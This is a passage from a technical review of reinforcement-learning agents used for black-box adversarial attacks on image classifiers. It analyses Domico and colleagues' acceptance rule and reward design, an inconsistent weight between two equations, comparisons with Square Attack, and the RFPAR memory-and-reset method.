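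Changing 36 values by the full 0.05 reaches the fixed limit of 0.3, since $0.05\sqrt{36}=0.3$. An agent that always chose values it had not yet changed would reach the limit in its eighth accepted step. After that, shrinking the perturbation to fit a new change also shrinks the older changes, so the effect of early mistakes can diminish.

The acceptance rule affects both what the agent can do and what it can learn. After a rejection, the image is unchanged and the reward is zero. This prevents harmful proposals from setting back the attack, but it also means that a proposal that would have raised the margin by 0.3 gets the same reward as one that had no effect.

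The rewards also keep the possible returns small. Domico and colleagues cut the margin off at zero, so the total reward for a success equals the starting margin. If an image starts with a margin of 0.90, a success earns 0.90 before discounting, and a failure that ends at 0.01 earns 0.89. No step can earn a negative reward, and a value estimate far above the starting margin must be wrong. But crossing the boundary earns almost no extra reward.

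PPO's critic still bootstraps, so the acceptance rule doesn't remove that source of instability. Clipping limits how much each batch can change the policy. Both the clipping range and the learning rate fall to zero by the end of training, so a success curve may level off only because the updates have become too small to change anything.

### How much comes from the rule?

Domico and colleagues trained each agent for 1,200 policy updates with three random seeds. The agents attacked three classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Over training, the success rate of the agents with a fixed limit rose by an average of 8.7 points against ViT-B/16, 9.3 against ResNet-50 and 13.2 against VGG-16. The agents without a fixed limit gained 5.1 to 9.7 points.

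The agents achieved most of their final success rate before they had learned much. Averaged over the two datasets, the trained agents with a fixed limit succeeded on 31% of training images against ViT-B/16, 49% against ResNet-50 and about 62% against VGG-16. Subtracting the gains gives starting rates of about 22%, 40% and 48%, so between 72% and 81% of the final success was present at the start. The split was similar in the first version of the paper.

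The acceptance rule may not explain all of the starting success. Domico and colleagues note that with a limit of zero, the success rate would equal the classifier's ordinary error rate, so their figures seem to include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Random changes may also occasionally fool the classifier without the rule. Separating these effects would require testing trained and untrained agents with and without the rule, a comparison the paper doesn't include.

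Square Attack gives another way to judge the learning, because it uses the same kind of rule with hand-designed random proposals. These are the results on images that the agents had not trained on, with an L2 limit of 0.3:

| Attacked classifier | Success, trained agent | Success, Square Attack | Mean queries, trained agent | Mean queries, Square Attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 53% | 315 | 335 |
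| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64% | 61% | 259 | 350 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 28% | 31% | 332 | 344 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 45% | 48% | 285 | 263 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 60% | 48% | 255 | 273 |
| ViT-B/16, SVHN | 32% | 29% | 344 | 262 |

The agent did better in four of the six cases. Its average success rate was 48%, compared with 45% for Square Attack and about 37% for the agents at the start of training. Learning thus turned rather poor random proposals into ones slightly better than Square Attack's, but a researcher could get most of that improvement by starting with better random proposals.

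The largest advantage over Square Attack that the paper reports came from an agent with no fixed limit on perturbation size. Against VGG-16 on SVHN, the agent succeeded on 65% of images, compared with 48% for Square Attack, and used 31% fewer queries. However, its successful perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Square Attack. Because the agent's perturbations were about 40% larger, the comparison is weak evidence of how much it learned.

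Training also takes many queries. With the first version's settings, the agent collects at least 4,096 steps for each policy update. If the revised agents used the same number, 1,200 updates would take at least 4.9 million queries. The agent's biggest saving in the table is 91 queries per success, against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. At that rate, it would need about 54,000 successful attacks to save as many queries as training used.

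Learning should help most where random proposals rarely succeed. If two of the 3,072 values had to change together, a random choice of five would include both about once in 470,000 proposals. An agent that had learned to recognise such pairs from earlier images could propose both in one step, and the acceptance rule would keep them. But the agent could still miss a useful combination of six values if every smaller part of it raised the margin.

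### A weight in two places

The agents without a fixed limit are harder to interpret because the paper's formulas use the weight $c$ inconsistently. This weight balances lowering the margin against keeping the perturbation small. The acceptance rule (Equation 8) applies it to the size term, while the reward (Equation 9) applies it to the margin term.

With $c=0.01$, the value Domico and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, these formulas can give results with opposite signs. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.10 and lengthens the perturbation by 0.05. The acceptance rule gives $0.10-0.01\times 0.05=0.0995$, which is positive, so the program keeps the change. The reward is $0.01\times 0.10-0.05=-0.049$, so the agent receives a penalty.

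An agent trained in exactly this way would do best to propose changes that the program rejects, since a rejection earns zero. The agents did learn to attack, so they probably trained with a different reward. Elsewhere in the revised paper, $c$ multiplies the size term, and the reported results fit that formula, since success and perturbation size both fall as $c$ rises. In the paper's first version, both rose with $c$. The weight may have moved between versions while one formula kept it in the old position. Anyone reproducing these agents should check the code first.

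### RFPAR: remembering the image and resetting the agent

*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) combines one-step learning with a memory of the best image. In its attack, RFPAR, the agent chooses a small number of pixels and sets each of their colour channels to its maximum or to zero. With the default settings, each action changes about two pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

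The agent learns with one-step REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its reward. The method uses no critic or bootstrapping. The reward is the fall in the source class's probability, plus 1 if the attack succeeds.

After each round of proposals, the program compares the new reward with the best so far and stores the better image. When the best reward has improved by less than 5% for three rounds in a row, the program resets the agent's weights and clears the memory. The reset agent then starts from the stored image.

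Resetting directly remedies early collapse. If an agent has come to propose nearly the same pixels every time, giving it new random weights makes its proposals varied again. But it then has to relearn anything useful it had learned before, which Song and colleagues concede wastes queries.

They tested the memory and the resets separately on six ImageNet classifiers. Adding the memory raised the success rate considerably. Resets without the memory made almost no difference, but adding them to an agent that had the memory raised success further and cut the average number of queries across the six classifiers by about a third, from about 755 to 507. This is one of the few direct tests of a remedy for a stuck attack agent, although it doesn't measure how similar the proposals were before and after a reset.

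RFPAR with both parts succeeded on 95.3% of images against ResNeXt50, using an average of 442 queries. Against the vision transformer ViT-B, it succeeded on only 64.1%. Doubling the maximum number of iterations from 100 to 200 raised the ViT-B success rate to 83.4%, so more than half of the failed attacks had just needed more iterations.

Song and colleagues turned to one-step learning after trying a multi-step version of REINFORCE that changed one pixel at a time. Its training objective oscillated widely, which they attribute to the order of the changes. Ten pixels can be changed in 3,628,800 orders, which all produce the same final image but can have different discounted returns. In the two-pixel example, the returns differ only slightly, at 1.33 for one order and 1.34 for the other.

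They don't test this explanation in a controlled experiment, and multi-step REINFORCE also has noisy returns for other reasons. The observation is still useful because REINFORCE doesn't bootstrap, so multi-step attack agents can evidently be unstable even when no value estimate feeds into its own target.

The two-pixel example shows a gap in Song and colleagues' theoretical argument for one-step learning. On a continuous path from the original image to an adversarial one, the source class's probability must pass through every value in between. Song and colleagues conclude that some intermediate image has a lower probability, and assume that the agent can reach one by making just one of the changes. In the example, an image with both pixels partly changed does have a lower margin, but an agent that changes one pixel at a time can't produce it. RFPAR, which changes two pixels per action by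 default, would avoid this problem but could still fail when three pixels must change together.
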